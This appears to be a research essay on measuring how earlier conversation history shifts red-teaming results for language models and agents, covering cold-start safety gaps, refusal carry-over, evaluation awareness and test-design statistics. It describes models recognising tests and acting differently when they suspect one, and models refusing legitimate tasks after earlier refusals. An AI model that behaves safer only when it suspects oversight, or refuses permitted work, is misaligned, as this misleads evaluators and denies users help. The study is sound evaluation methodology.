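Earlier prompts can also make a target model look safer than it is. The invented example in which ten ordinary tasks concealed a weakness is realistic. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had AI agents (language models that can act through tools) do up to twenty routine jobs before asking them to do something harmful. The agents were much more likely to comply with the harmful request when it came first.

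### Ordinary tasks before a harmful request

Sun and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, built 16 simulated settings, including a bank account, an email inbox and a personnel system, each with three to eight tools. They wrote 400 harmful requests, which they call threats. In the personnel system, for instance, a user asks the agent to cancel the health benefits of an employee who has complained of discrimination. They also wrote tasks that use the same tools but have nothing to do with safety, such as looking up an employee's record.

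The agent completed 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 randomly chosen ordinary tasks before the threat arrived, calling the tools and reading the results as it would in real use. The same 400 threats appeared at all eight depths, so the experiment measures a context effect in the strict sense. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each session and judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful action or meant to. The safety rate is the share of threats for which it found neither, and the attack success rate is the remaining share. Sun and colleagues ran the experiment three times on seven open-weight models.

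| Safety rate after | 0 tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

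All seven models were safer after twenty tasks than after none. The context effect ranged from about minus 52 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B to minus 9 for Gemma4-26B. A single task produced 33 of the 52 points on Llama-3.1-8B but almost none of the gain on Qwen3-4B.

Sun and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic, but Gemma4-26B was slightly less safe after three tasks (85.8%) than after one (87.7%), and Llama-3.1-8B was slightly less safe after fifteen (55.8%) than after seven (56.7%). These dips are small compared with the overall rise. The three runs agreed closely, with standard deviations of at most 1.6 points, but they all used the same 400 threats, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the models would respond to other threats.

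The effect also appeared on two sets of harmful tasks by other researchers. On AgentHarm, which has 176 openly harmful tasks, twenty ordinary tasks raised the safety rate by 23 points on average, and by 47 points for Llama-3.3-70B. On the 2,000 tasks of Agent Safety Bench, the average gain was 8 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to subtler requests and a stricter judge, a model trained for that benchmark. If the judge accounts for much of the difference, some of the larger effects may depend on how Claude Opus 4.6 judges long sessions, since a judge's verdicts can also drift.

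The system prompt also mattered. In the main experiment, it told the model only that it was a helpful assistant with access to tools. When Sun and colleagues added two sentences about putting safety first and refusing harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B still rose from 14.8% with no history to 87.4% after twenty tasks, a larger gap than before. But the added sentences removed the effect for Qwen3.5-9B, which started at 78.6% and finished at 78.8%.

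### Which part of the history mattered

To find out what made the agents safer, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the history. In some versions they replaced only the agent's replies, using a stock phrase of agreement, unrelated random text or nothing. In others they replaced only the ordinary requests, or both the requests and the replies. The table shows the safety rate after twenty exchanges of each kind, averaged across all seven models and separately for three of them.

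| History before the threat | Average | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 5.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Real requests, real replies | 72% | 57.8% | 79.1% | 67.4% |
| Real requests, stock agreement | 81% | 90.5% | 83.7% | 72.1% |
| Real requests, random replies | 85% | 91.7% | 83.7% | 75.8% |
| Real requests, empty replies | 71% | 49.9% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Random requests, real replies | 64% | 60.5% | 71.7% | 72.7% |
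| Empty requests, real replies | 62% | 42.0% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Random text on both sides | 62% | 70.4% | 56.5% | 77.2% |
| Empty on both sides | 54% | 22.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% |

Adding the real requests to an empty history raised safety by about 17 points on average, and adding the real replies raised it by 8. Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests are the main cause. They suggest that a series of ordinary tasks activates an "agent persona" that makes the model more careful, and that declaring the role in the standing instructions isn't enough to activate it.

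The averages support the claim about requests, but several models don't fit the explanation. Qwen3.5-9B was safer after twenty exchanges of random text (77.2%) than after twenty real tasks (67.4%), though nothing in random text suggests that the model is working as an agent. On Llama-3.1-8B, one exchange of random text raised the safety rate to 39.0%, about as high as one real task did. For that model, much of the increase seems to have come from the test no longer being at the start of the conversation.

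Sun and colleagues' results contradict their claim that any preceding context makes an agent safer than none. Empty exchanges lowered Qwen3-30B's safety rate by about 10 points, and random text lowered it by about 3. Qwen3-4B's rate fell 8 points after empty exchanges and 6 after random text. Unlike this filler, ordinary tasks improved safety consistently across the seven models.

Changes to the simulated setting do not explain the rise in safety. The ordinary tasks do change the setting, for example by paying a bill or moving a meeting, and such changes might make some threats harder to carry out. But safety rose at least as much on average in the versions with stock or random replies, where the agent never called a tool and so left the setting unchanged.

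Sun and colleagues also recorded each model's internal representations, or hidden states, as it began its reply to a threat. With no history, most of these hidden states lay in a region associated with unsafe outcomes. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards a region associated with safe outcomes. A straight line between the regions separated safe from unsafe outcomes with over 90% accuracy. The shift accompanies the safer behaviour, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether moving the hidden states across the line would change the behaviour.

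### What a late test can miss

Sun and colleagues present the result as a defence. They recommend that developers have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before giving users access to it, and keep those tasks in the conversation. Completing real tasks first barely changed how well the agents did their work. The same result means that anyone who tests an agent only after a stretch of routine work will underestimate how often it fails on the first request of a new session.

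With Gemma4-26B, the safest of the seven models, about 68 of the 400 threats succeeded when they came first, and about 33 succeeded after twenty tasks. A tester who tested only late in the session would report less than half the failure rate that a user would see in a new chat. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tester would report 42% instead of 94%.

Shuffling the order of the tests does not remove the effect of earlier prompts, since only one request in a session can come first. If a tester divided the attempts on Llama-3.1-8B evenly among the eight depths and published only the average, the safety rate would be 47%, which would hide the rate of under 6% for first requests. An attacker can start a new chat at any time, so the rate for first requests is worth reporting separately.

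Warm-up makes this less of a concern only if every real session includes it. A company that runs its own agent can put the warm-up tasks at the start of each conversation, and testers should then leave them there so that they test the agent people use. Users who send the whole history themselves through an API can leave the warm-up out. The extra text also adds a little processing to every later turn, although Sun and colleagues claim almost zero overhead. They tested warm-up only against single, direct requests, not against an attacker who adapts to the agent's replies.

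### Refusals that carry over

When testers run a suite of tests in one chat, most of the history is usually other attacks and the target's replies to them, often refusals. The history in the main experiment consisted of filing and bookkeeping instead.

Sun and colleagues came close to testing it in an appendix. They filled the history with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal they had written, and then sent a new threat. After twenty of these refusals, the models' safety rates on the 400 threats were between 90% and 99%. In a fresh context, 94% of the threats had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, but after the refusals at most 10% did. A tester who reached that point in a session with Llama would see few threats succeed, even though nearly all of them would succeed in a new chat.

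The models also became more likely to refuse legitimate requests. With no earlier conversation, Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the ordinary tasks, but after twenty refusals it refused 14.8% of them. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.6% to 12.8% and Gemma4-4B from 15.7% to 20.8%, while Qwen3-30B stayed below 1%. Mixing harmful and harmless requests in one chat can therefore distort both results, lowering the rate of successful attacks and raising the rate of needless refusals.

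Refusals don't always make the next refusal more likely, though. On AgentHarm, a history of refusals cut Qwen3-30B's safety rate from 63% to 22%, while the same kind of history raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 35% to 94%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the refusals confused Qwen3-30B because they did not resemble anything the model would have written itself. A tester can't assume that earlier refusals will hide weaknesses in every model, since they exposed some in Qwen3-30B.

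It is also unclear why refusals carry over where they do. The model may be copying the pattern of its apparent earlier replies, drawing a sensible conclusion about a user who has just made twenty harmful requests in a row, or recognising a test. The appendix's results don't distinguish between these explanations. Because the refusals were supplied, the results also don't show how often refusals would build up naturally. A target as permissive as Llama-3.1-8B would comply with most early probes and so build up a history of compliance instead. Sun and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2026), who found that examples of harmful compliance in the prompt got models past their safeguards. A shared conversation might therefore exaggerate the difference between a cautious target and a permissive one, because each would tend to repeat its early responses.

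Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, used refusals that the models had produced themselves. They built conversations from existing sets of questions and checked whether a refusal on one question made a refusal on the next more likely. If $R$ stands for a refusal and $N$ for any other reply, their measure of carry-over is

$$T = P(R \mid R) + P(N \mid N)$$

where the reply after the bar is the preceding one. Without any carry-over, $T$ equals 1. Since $P(N \mid N) = 1 - P(R \mid N)$, the amount above 1 is simply the difference that a preceding refusal makes:

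$$T - 1 = P(R \mid R) - P(R \mid N)$$

On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply, so $T$ was 1.57. On another set, Do-Not-Answer, $T$ was 1.59. Other behaviors carried over less, with $T$ at about 1.13 for false answers to factual questions and between 1.14 and 1.33 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

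These numbers overstate the influence of one reply on the next. Simhi and colleagues had sorted the questions so that each resembled the one before it. A model that refuses one question about forging documents will probably refuse a similar question even in a fresh chat. When they shuffled the questions so that topics changed randomly, refusals carried over much less. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation, but we would also expect this drop if much of the clustering came from the similarity of the questions.

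A smaller experiment avoids the problem by comparing responses to the same question when the model had refused the previous one and when it had not. On Llama-3.1-8B, the only model tested this way, $T$ was 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer. A preceding refusal therefore made another more likely by about 17 and 5 percentage points, far less than the 57 and 59 in the main comparison. Carry-over is probably real, but it seems modest after one natural refusal rather than twenty identical ones.

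Changing the subject between probes may reduce the effect of earlier prompts, but it does not restore a fresh context. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, twenty exchanges of random text raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate from under 6% to 70%. The user can also reduce a model's early caution by explaining a harmless purpose. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studied users with harmless aims whose opening question looked malicious. Across 14 models, the first reply met between 10.5% and 37.6% of the user's legitimate information needs. After harmless clarifications, the range was 37.0% to 75.2%.

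### Confusion can look like caution

An attack can also fail late in a conversation because the target model has lost track of the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing ability tests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Models averaged 90% when given the whole instruction at once and 65% when given it in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, and in every model tested, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model had made a wrong assumption, it tended to build on it and not recover.

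None of those tasks was harmful, but the same weakness would affect a harmful request that a tester spreads over several turns. If the target agrees to help but mixes up the details and produces something useless, a judge who looks only for usable harmful output will record a failed attack, even though the safeguard did nothing. The attack might have succeeded with a more capable model or a clearer request. Laban and colleagues' finding applies less to a session in which every probe is complete in itself, because they measured the effect of incomplete instructions, not of earlier unrelated tasks.

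Later work suggests that the loss is at least partly avoidable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered a large part of the lost performance. A persistent human attacker would presumably correct the model, so scripted tests may hide more weaknesses in this way than live ones.

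In the cold-start experiments, an agent's safety rate rose while its ability to use tools fell. When Sun and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate rose from about 5% to 92%. But a similar history cut the same model's accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, from 82% to 53%. When stock phrases of agreement replaced the replies, accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, apparently because the model had learned from the history that it could answer requests without calling tools. An agent that doesn't call tools can't carry out harmful requests that require them, such as transferring someone's money.

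Confusion does not explain the main result, because the same model scored slightly higher on API-Bank after twenty real tasks than before them (87% against 80%). Testers can check for confusion by placing an ordinary task of similar difficulty where the probe would go. If the target fails that task too, its failure to cause harm on the probe is poor evidence of safety.

### Recognising a test

Twenty harmful requests in a row on unrelated subjects look little like normal use. A model that noticed this might behave better for the rest of the session, and the tests would then miss the behaviour they were meant to find. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness.

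Models can tell tests from real use fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each company scored highest among that company's models. But the models read whole transcripts and were asked directly, so they may notice less in the middle of a task.

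No published study seems to have measured whether a model's suspicion builds up from one probe to the next. The closest figures are averages or comparisons between formats. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives percentages for all turns in Anthropic's behavioural audits. The model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test in 6.8% of turns, and it said so in 1.1%. Another 9.4% were unclear. Because these figures are averaged over all turns, they can't show whether the model was more suspicious in late turns than in early ones.

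Anthropic had earlier withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Willison (2025). The suite used many variants of three scenarios, and Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the others as tests without saying so. The company was concerned about the similarity between variants, not about one variant alerting the model to the next.

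Other evidence suggests that a longer session doesn't always reveal that it is a test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a model play the user from there. This simulated user steered the session towards a situation that might tempt the agent to exceed its instructions, such as finding a colleague's password when the agent's own had stopped working. In 900 of these audits, covering three recent models, the target raised the possibility that it was in a test five times and never concluded that it was. The same check flagged one of the 100 original sessions. A judge comparing transcripts with real ones rated the continued sessions about as realistic as their originals, and sessions that a model had invented from the start clearly less realistic.

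Here a long history helped disguise the test because the history was real. The continuation lasted at most three exchanges, so it doesn't show what would happen after twenty temptations in a row. Lim and Neo also counted suspicion only when the model stated it, and a model can suspect a test without saying so.

*SayDo (2026)* tests models on hazardous tasks for robots, and longer interaction again went with less suspicion. The models' reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and in 6% of episodes where they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The two formats differ in much more than length, so this comparison doesn't measure build-up either.

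In the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, hiding some unsafe behavior, or the more obviously dangerous tasks may have both raised suspicion and drawn refusals. Suspicion did not always prevent unsafe actions. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

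Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of testing, and found that this made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to tempt the model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. The effect may well differ between models and kinds of test.

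A build-up of suspicion over a session would be hard to measure. One approach would be to estimate the model's suspicion from its internal activity after each test prompt. But experiments on Llama-3.1-8B in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) suggested that such estimates can reflect a prompt's format, such as numbered options and stock wording, rather than any judgement about whether the prompt is a test. A session of benchmark questions accumulates that formatting too, so a rising estimate could mean only that the text looks more and more like a benchmark.

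### Why some histories expose and others conceal

The evidence that conversations weaken safeguards is compatible with these findings because the conversation histories were different. In most of the multi-turn attacks, the attacker chose each message to bring the target closer to a harmful answer. In the cold-start experiments, the agent first did ordinary tasks that were not meant to lead it toward harm. Those tasks gave it no reason to accept the threat, which arrived as an abrupt change of purpose.

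In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing after the model had refused. Almost all replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were by the eleventh, and the decline continued more slowly in longer conversations. The models' early refusals did not protect them in the way that the prefilled refusals protected Llama-3.1-8B. The simulated user pursued one goal indirectly, often with messages that a safety filter passed as harmless. The prefilled history contained separate, openly harmful requests, and the next threat had the same form. An earlier refusal may help a model refuse another blunt request but do little to help it refuse a softer version of the same request.

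The two studies may disagree partly because they started with different models and requests. Models that are safe almost 100% of the time at the start have almost no room to improve, while Llama-3.1-8B, which started at under 6%, had little room to get worse. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma4-26B started at 83% and still became safer.

Harmless context can shift results in either direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals more helpful, placed one harmless question on a related subject before each harmful request. Its detector, which reads a model's internal activity for signs that a refusal is called for, fired on 93.0% of requests without the extra question and 89.5% with it. The drop is small and is in the detector's signal rather than the model's behaviour, but it is in the opposite direction from the cold-start result. A question on the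 same subject as the attack can serve as a first step towards it, unlike a request to check a bank balance.

The internal measurements are consistent with this. In their study of state-dependent failures, Li and colleagues saw hidden states drift away from refusal as an attacker steered the conversation, while Sun and colleagues saw them drift towards safe outcomes as the agent did routine work. So the number of turns before a probe is not enough to predict whether the context will make the target more or less safe. A tester also needs to record what those turns contained, how the target answered them and whether they led towards the probe. None of these experiments combined the two kinds of history, for example by having an agent do twenty routine jobs before an attacker began to steer it, although a real attacker could easily do that.

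### Deployed frontier models

Nobody has yet shown that the cold-start gap exists in the most capable commercial systems. Sun and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and there seems to be no independent replication. They left out closed models because of the cost, because they needed access to hidden states, and because a company's external filters might block a threat before it reached the model. They argue that the effect is probably general because it appears in four model families. That is a reasonable guess, but all four families consist of fairly small open models, and in one of them two sentences of safety instructions closed the gap.

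Earlier prompts may have a different effect in deployed products, whose standing instructions often run to many pages and might act as a warm-up before the user has typed anything. These products may also fail so rarely on the first request that starting with ordinary tasks could lower the failure rate only slightly. Even so, a fall from 2% to 1% would hide half the failures, and testers would need thousands of attempts to detect the change.

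The evidence on refusals has the same gap. Simhi and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found some carry-over of sycophancy ($T$ as high as 1.40 for Opus), but they left out refusals because filters on the companies' APIs would have interfered. Ordinary users interact with the filter as well as the model, and a filter that processes the whole conversation could have its own context effect. Testers of a deployed system therefore have to measure the effect on the whole system, whichever part causes it.

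## Comparing the same test with and without a history

Testers can measure the context effect by sending exactly the same probe after different histories and comparing how often it succeeds. Sun and colleagues measured the cold-start gap this way, using the same 400 threats at every depth. The standing instructions, model version, settings and judge must also stay the same.

The change to the history can be as small as one message. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) edited one earlier message in each of 60 everyday conversations so that a danger was either present or absent. In one conversation, a garage has 2.10 metres of headroom and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. The final request, the images and the earlier replies were the same in both versions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each final reply went along with the user's plan.

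| Model | Went along, danger present | Went along, danger gone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

Removing the danger raised the rate by 64 to 72 percentage points. Each figure covers 180 attempts, so chance can't explain a gap that large. Only one message differed between the conversations being compared. The gap was still 57 to 66 points in the half of the conversations where the earlier replies were neutral acknowledgements. The models were right to change their answers, because the plan had become safe. In red-teaming, however, the target should usually refuse the probe whatever came before it, so a change in the success rate means the safeguards depend on the history.

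Results are harder to interpret when the last message varies along with the history, as it did in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. In that paper, replies became less safe even as more of the user's messages passed a safety filter. This suggests that the earlier turns had an effect, but a message that passes the filter can still be a more effective attack than the one before it.

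The probe also has to make sense on its own. A probe such as "and how would I do the second one?" will fail in a fresh context because nothing there identifies "the second one". The measured context effect would then reflect that missing information. Testers can avoid this by including all the necessary information in the probe, even if the wording sounds a little stiff at the end of a long chat.

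### Four histories to compare

A useful comparison sends each probe after four different histories.

| History | What comes before the probe | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the standing instructions | The success rate in a new chat |
| Ordinary use | Harmless tasks on other subjects | The effect of being partway through a conversation |
| Earlier refused probes | Harmful requests, each followed by a refusal | Carry-over from refusals |
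| Earlier successful probes | The same harmful requests, each followed by compliance | Carry-over from compliance |

Suppose a probe succeeds 20% of the time with no history, 12% after ordinary use, 4% after refused probes and 30% after successful ones. Ordinary use lowers the rate by 8 points and a run of refusals lowers it by 16, so about half of the drop after refusals might have happened in any conversation. The user's earlier requests were the same in the last two cases, so the difference between 4% and 30% comes entirely from the target's earlier replies. With this target, a tester who ran the whole campaign in one chat could get very different results depending on how the target responded to the first few probes.

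The three conversations should have the same number of turns and roughly the same length. Refusals tend to be short and completed tasks long, so a difference in results might otherwise come from the amount of text. The position of a refusal may also matter. To test this, Li and colleagues inserted a written refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history in their study of state-dependent failures.

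Testers should mix the four conditions throughout each day of testing. If they send all the fresh probes on Monday and all the others on Thursday, a model update on Wednesday will look like a context effect.

### Scripted and live histories

Testers can write or record a history in advance, including the target's replies, and place it before the probe. They can also send only the earlier user messages and let the target answer each one live.

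A script gives every attempt the same history and can be reused across models. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to test the quality of ordinary answers. It took single instructions from an existing test and preceded each with up to seven related questions and replies written by GPT-4. A judge compared each model's answer at the end of the conversation with its answer to the instruction alone. The answer from the conversation won 40.2% of comparisons for GPT-5 Chat and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B.

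To test how much the scripted replies mattered, Graf and colleagues replaced them with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores of six versions of one small model, Olmo 3 7B, moved by at most 2 points, and their ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the source of the replies matters little, but both scripts contained fluent answers to harmless questions. A scripted refusal can differ much more from what the target would write, which may be why the refusals in the cold-start study made Qwen3-30B less safe. Copying refusals from the target's own earlier sessions reduces the risk of such a mismatch.

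Live histories are closer to real use because they contain the target's own habits and mistakes. But no two are exactly alike, and the tester can't choose whether the target refuses. Comparing finished conversations that had early refusals with those that had early successes can mislead, because the ones with early successes often began with milder requests.

A tester can compare the effects of an earlier refusal and an earlier success by starting every chat with the same borderline probe. If that probe succeeds in about half of all fresh chats, the tester can send it in 200 of them and follow it with the same second probe every time. The first probe will succeed in about 100 chats and be refused in about 100, purely by chance. This works poorly for a probe that rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 2%, the tester would need about 5,000 chats to collect 100 successes, so a script is more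 practical.

As a halfway option, the tester can replay recorded user messages and edit the model's replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. On the tasks with a right or wrong outcome, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. About a quarter of these outcomes changed, but the overall success rate rose by less than 6 percentage points.

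Li and colleagues also checked whether the models had improved only because the history was shorter. In 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The average improvement was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. The models were tested on tasks such as mathematics and database queries, so the result doesn't show that a model's own replies weaken its safeguards.

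The user's messages in a recorded script can't adapt to the model's new replies. For red-teaming, it makes sense to measure the context effect with scripts, which keep everything else the same, and then run fewer live conversations to see whether the effect appears there too.

### Different weaknesses behind similar averages

Two conditions can have almost the same success rate and still expose different weaknesses. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) found this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, which tested models that are now old. They sent each harmful request as a single message and as the same text split over several turns, then labelled the replies by hand. Across 382 labelled cases and eight models, the average success rate was 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations.

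The results for individual models were much less even. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only in multi-turn form, so a developer who tested it with only single messages would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only as a single message, and none worked only in multi-turn form.

Confusion probably explains part of the difference. Gibbs and colleagues judged that GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single messages but only 16.7% of the conversations. Claude 3 Opus understood about 90% of both.

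The percentages also rest on few cases, with 382 spread across eight models, an average of under 50 each. The figures for Claude 3 Opus match 5 and 1 out of 12 successful attacks. If those were the real counts, only six attacks changed outcome, and six coin tosses would split 5 to 1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once and acknowledge that random variation could have affected the size of the difference. Their study also differs from a fixed-probe test, because dividing the text over several turns changes the last message as well as the history.

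Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison in reverse with current models. They combined all the user's messages and images from each of 195 conversations into one request. The average safety rate, the share of cases in which a model dealt properly with the danger, fell only from 57.4% to 56.2%, but the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash rose by 6.5 points and the rate for MiMo-V2.6-Flash fell by 10.8. Combining the messages also removed the model's chances to step in earlier, so the history was again not the only thing that changed.

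A table that pairs each probe's results with and without a history shows changes in individual results that an average does not. In this invented example, a tester sends each of 200 different probes twice, once in a fresh context and once after a history of ordinary tasks.

| | Succeeds after the history | Fails after the history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds in a fresh context** | 20 | 18 | 38 |
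| **Fails in a fresh context** | 12 | 150 | 162 |
| **Total** | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The success rate is 19% in a fresh context and 16% after the history, so the average context effect is minus 3 points. *McNemar's test* checks whether a difference like this could be due to chance. It ignores the 170 probes that gave the same result twice and looks at the 30 that changed. If the history makes no difference on average, about as many should change in one direction as in the other. With $b$ probes that succeed only in a fresh context and $c$ that succeed only after the history, the test statistic is

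$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(18-12)^2}{18+12} = 1.2$$

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so chance could easily produce this difference. When $b+c$ is small, as it was for Claude 3 Opus, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The true average effect could plausibly lie between about minus 8 and plus 2 points, whereas the range would be minus 10 to plus 4 for two unrelated sets of 200 probes with the same success rates. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to all four histories at once.

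The tester could correctly report no significant difference between the two success rates, even though 30 of the 50 weaknesses found appeared in only one condition. Testing only in fresh contexts would have missed 12 weaknesses, and testing only after the history would have missed 18.

### Two fresh runs also disagree

Some of those 30 weaknesses may not depend on the history, because the target's replies are partly random. If a probe succeeds with probability $p$ whatever the context, two attempts will give different results with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% for a probe that succeeds half the time, 32% for one that succeeds one time in five, and about 4% for one that succeeds one time in fifty.

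The tester therefore needs a second run of the same 200 probes in fresh contexts. If the two fresh runs also disagree on about 30 probes, the history may have had no effect. If they disagree on only four, the history probably caused most of the changes.

A second run after the history makes the comparison more exact. For a probe that succeeds with probability $p_0$ in a fresh context and $p_h$ after the history, let $D_{0h}$ be the chance that one attempt of each kind disagrees. Let $D_{00}$ be the chance that two fresh attempts disagree, and $D_{hh}$ the chance that two attempts after the history do. Then

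$$D_{0h} - \frac{D_{00} + D_{hh}}{2} = (p_h - p_0)^2$$

The right-hand side is the square of the context effect. Averaging it over all the probes and taking the square root gives the typical size of the effect, even if positive and negative effects cancel out in the overall success rate. Suppose the fresh and history runs disagree on 15% of probes, two fresh runs on 12% and two history runs on 10%. The average of the last two is 11%, so the extra disagreement is 4%. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so the typical context effect would be about 20 points in one direction or the other, although the average is only minus 3. With 200 probes, each of these percentages is uncertain by 4 or 5 points, so the tester would want more attempts per probe before relying on the result.

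Identical runs often give different results. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and had a judge label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen repeated this five times at each of several settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the replies are. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label over the five runs, depending on the model. Labels would differ less often over two runs than over five, but still often enough to matter in a comparison like the one above.

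Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts still changed label. Larsen attributes this to small differences in hardware calculations and to the judge, which alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model. Li and colleagues found similar variation when they edited one earlier reply at a time. They picked 60 edits that had seemed to have large effects and ran each twice more at temperature 0. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or no change) in all three runs.

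The amount of disagreement also depends on the subject of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 89.3% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 replies received the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. A tester therefore has to measure the noise level on the same probes, with the same target and judge, instead of subtracting a figure from another study.

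Without that measurement, even a large difference is hard to interpret. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took 180 real conversations and had GPT-5.4 mini answer the final user message twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without it. A judge model counted only differences that could change what the user would do, such as a different recommendation or a refusal in place of an answer. Dropping the history changed 44.7% of the answers, with a plausible range of 34% to 56%. This figure is weighted toward the source with more eligible conversations.

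The history almost certainly caused some of those changes, because the answers with the full conversation also satisfied the user's request better, by about half a point on a 0-to-4 scale. But Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so nobody knows how often two answers to the same full conversation would have differed. Many of the final messages were also incomplete without the earlier messages, a problem that a self-contained probe avoids. He excluded dangerous and high-stakes subjects, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often history changes the result of a red-teaming probe.

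Tannenbaum also replaced the history with a summary of up to 160 words. The answers were about as satisfying as those from the full conversation, but 30.8% differed materially from the full-conversation answers. If random variation doesn't account for this, a product that shortens long chats may behave differently from the version tested with the full text.

*B-score* (2025), a method for detecting bias, compares 30 answers to the same question in separate conversations with 30 answers in one continuous conversation. It uses the difference to study how a model responds to its own earlier answers. A single continuous conversation is not enough for a fixed-probe test, because the history changes at every turn and the whole chat is only one independent sample. The tester would need many such chats and would have to compare them turn by turn.

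### Balancing the order of probes

Sometimes testers have to send several probes in one conversation, perhaps because each session takes an hour to set up. If probe A always comes first and probe D always comes last, a difference between their results could be due to their positions. Shuffling the probes for each conversation balances their positions over many conversations, but with only a few, some probes can easily appear early more often than others.

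A balanced set of sequences avoids that. For four probes, these four are enough:

| Conversation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Across the sequences, each probe appears in every position once and immediately follows every other probe once. The tester runs each sequence in the same number of new conversations, each starting from a clean state. The tester needs one sequence per probe when the number of probes is even, and usually two per probe when it is odd.

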